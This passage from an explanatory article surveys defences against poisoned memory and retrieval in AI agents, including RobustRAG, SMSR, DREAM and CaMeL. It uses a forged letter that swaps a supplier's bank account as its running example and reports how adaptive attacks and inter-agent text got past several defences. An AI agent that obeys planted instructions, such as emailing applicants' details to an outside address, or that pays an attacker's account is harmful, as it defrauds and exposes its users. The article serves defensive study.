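| Honest votes for 2210 | Planted votes for 9034 | Is 2210 certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No |
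| 1 | 1 | No |

In general, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, counting only honest passages that remain in the results. With at most *p* planted passages, the leading answer is certain to win if

*a* − *b* > *p*

This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because each passage has only one vote.

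The guarantee depends on an assumed maximum number of planted passages, which the program can't check. It doesn't help when the store has only one accurate note on the subject, as a personal store often does. It also protects the majority answer even when that answer is out of date. If Northfield really moves to an account ending in 7755, three old notes will outvote the one new letter, whereas a supersession rule would select the letter, whether genuine or forged. When an answer requires several passages, reading them separately can lose the connection, for example if one contains the ordinary account and another the escrow rule for large orders. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't need facts from several passages.

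Free-text answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "2210" and "the account ending 2210". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer from the rest. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next token.

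When one of ten passages was planted, RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, guaranteed correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Accuracy under actual attacks was higher than these minimums. With Mistral-7B on one short-answer set, the keyword version of RobustRAG had a guaranteed accuracy of 38% but was right 72% of the time under each attack tested. Across the short-answer tests with Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from 37% to 97% without a defence to between 3% and 15%. Without an attack, its accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary retrieval.

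Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was a harder test because most of the five retrieved passages were planted. The guarantee doesn't apply there, which helps explain why attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time or more.

### Random samples and a vote

Sharma designed the second part of SMSR to defend against planted entries with valid signatures. The program retrieves the 20 best matches, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge, also a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the program picks the most common label.

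With one planted entry among the 20, each sample has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. If the model always follows the planted entry when it appears, the attacker wins when at least three of the five samples include it:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The bound is therefore 10.4%. In 450 trials on invented company policies, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. When an attacker instead used ordinary conversation to get the agent itself to save the false policy, SMSR cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

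The bound rises quickly with more planted entries, to 40% for two and 68% for three. It is also weak in a small store. With ten honest entries and one planted entry, the bound was 41.5%, and the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. Keeping the bound under about 10% requires roughly 19 retrieved entries for each planted one.

Random sampling can lose honest entries in the same way. If only one of the 20 entries contains Northfield's real account number, that entry will also be missing from three quarters of the samples. Sharma found that the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell only from 90% to 85%, but this was in the store with ten honest entries.

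The judge is also a problem because it can label an answer malicious only if it can tell which answer is right, and in normal use it may have no way to choose between 2210 and 9034. Counting identically worded answers instead worked badly because the false answers were worded alike while the honest ones varied. In one set of 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with this method and 13% with the judge. Grouping answers by meaning might work without knowing the right answer, but Sharma didn't test it.

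A-MemGuard, an alternative without a proven bound, let through only 3.8% of attacks in Sharma's comparison. Sharma's version compares an answer based on memory with one from the model's weights, and uses the answer from the weights if they disagree. The weights don't contain private facts such as a user's account number, so this method would presumably discard a correct number along with a false one.

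### Repairing a poisoned store

Deleting the fraudster's letter doesn't remove notes that the agent wrote after reading it. If each note records its sources, a program can trace everything derived from the letter. If the store also keeps earlier versions, the program can restore what those notes replaced. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback for this reason. It also recommends regular checks of stored entries, which current defences usually examine only when they are written. It notes that no method is yet guaranteed to remove a deleted entry's influence. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as failed if the harmful meaning survives deletion or correction, or if legitimate memories disappear with it.

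DREAM, presented by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, lowers the ranking of suspicious entries without tracing or deleting them. Every entry has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its cosine similarity in a search. If the false sentence about Northfield has a similarity of 0.96 and its weight falls to 0.2, its score becomes 0.19. The program adjusts the weights in repeated rounds:

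1. It adds a little random noise to each embedding.
2. It scores how similar the result is to the original and how well it stands out from the average of the store.
3. It marks entries that score unusually low as suspicious and reduces their weights, taking account of how useful each entry has been in earlier tasks.
4. It raises the weights of entries that pass the test and have proved useful.

On a medical-records agent running GPT-5.4 mini, the DREAM defence cut the success rate of the AgentPoison attack from 100% to 2% and that of the MINJA attack from 91% to 2%. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions rose by 14 percentage points in the AgentPoison test and 7 in the MINJA test. On a question-answering agent, MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time, down from 91%. With DREAM, a batch of ten questions took less than half as long as with A-MemGuard, another defence, and used 38% fewer tokens.

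These results may not carry over to plain false facts. DREAM's test depends largely on the position of an embedding, and a sentence with the wrong account number has almost the same embedding as one with the right number. The method also assumes that most entries are not poisoned, and its results appear sensitive to the exact scoring formula. Removing one of the score's three terms raised AgentPoison's success rate on the medical agent from 2% to 77%, even though that term is calculated entirely from another and adds no new information about an entry.

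### Limiting what the agent can do

A program can restrict an agent's actions without deciding whether a text is hostile. CaMeL does this by separating the choice of steps from the reading of outside text, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. For the request "Pay Northfield's latest invoice", it could work like this:

1. A planning model reads the request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the account and makes the payment.
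2. A second model, which has no access to sensitive tools, reads the retrieved text and extracts the account number.
3. The software running the plan tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before calling a tool.

If the fraudster's letter also tells the agent to forward the user's emails, the agent won't forward them, because the plan has no step that sends email. This protection works even if every detector misses the instruction and it misleads the second model. But the false account number still reaches the payment step as ordinary data. Only a security rule can stop it, such as one that allows payments only to accounts the user has approved.

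Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent passes work to others. They left such rules out because the results would depend on which ones they chose. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The remaining attacks succeeded through text passed between agents. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email their details to an outside address. The main agent included a summary of the database in its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model received the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

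An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to be larger for weaker ones.

Memory can create the same gap between sessions. If an agent saves a line from a web page and the program later loads it with the developer's instructions, a planning model may trust it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the "external" label to the memory entry, so the label lasts across sessions and the program can check it before a tool call. MemLineage builds on Fides, a planner that tracks how secret and trustworthy each piece of data is and refuses tool calls that break a rule.

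These designs rule out tasks in which outside text has to determine the steps. An agent can't carry out "Do what my accountant's email asks", for example, because the planner would have to read the email. For the same reason, it can't follow a repair guide or a saved procedure from an untrusted source. The plan can include alternatives for outside data to select from, but the data can't add a step that the planner didn't foresee.

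A simpler rule is to block payments, outgoing mail and similar actions once the agent has read any outside text. For an agent that searches a store of emails and documents, this would block most useful actions, so the program would need to let the user approve them.

Asking the user to confirm takes little computing time, but it protects only a user who notices the error. The request "Pay Northfield €4,000?" doesn't show that the account has changed. A better request would show that earlier payments went to the account ending 2210, and that the new account, ending 9034, comes from a letter received last week. The user could then call Northfield on a number from an older document. None of the tests described here measured how often people would catch such a change, and frequent requests would probably lead them to approve without reading.

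### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the poisoned text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks in this way to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). They got past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and another repeats the user's request after that text. Attack success against these two rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adapted ones.

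This evidence is a strong reason to treat a defence's results against fixed attacks as its best case, although none of it comes from tests of memory poisoning, and an attacker who can only send an email may get little feedback on what worked. The same caution applies to the MPBench detectors, to AM-Sentry, as Torres and colleagues acknowledge, and to the defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, except for RobustRAG's proven bound. It also applies to DREAM, whose main tests used attacks designed before it existed.

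RobustRAG's bound holds against attackers who adapt, provided they plant no more passages than the bound is calculated for. SMSR's calculation also covers any wording of the planted entries, but Sharma concedes that an attacker might learn to write answers that fool the judge. CaMeL limits what the planning model can read, so rewording an instruction doesn't defeat it. Peters-Gill and colleagues broke it by finding a path around that limit, which a developer can close once it is known.

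### What a laptop or phone can run

| Defence | Extra work | On a personal device |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter saving rule in the agent's instructions | Almost none | Practical |
| Signed entries | Under a microsecond per retrieved entry | Practical, if the key is safe |
| PromptArmor as tested in MPBench | A 70-billion-weight model reads new text | Usually needs a server |
| AM-Sentry, strictest policy with screen | Up to two model calls per new entry and a check at each search | Possible, but less effective with an 8-billion-weight model |
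| RobustRAG | 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question | Possible for short answers |
| SMSR's vote | Ten model calls per question instead of one | Slow |
| DREAM | Arithmetic on the stored embeddings | Probably practical |
| CaMeL | A planning model, a reading model and software to track data | Needs a capable planning model |
| Confirmation before a payment | The user's attention | Practical |

RobustRAG's times were measured with Mistral-7B on a data-centre chip. The slowdown may be greater on a laptop, which can process fewer passages at once. SMSR's samples can also run in parallel on a server, where Sharma estimates they take only about twice as long as a single answer. On a phone, they would mostly run one after another. A program could use these slower checks only for questions whose answers lead to a payment or an outgoing message, and use ordinary retrieval for the rest.
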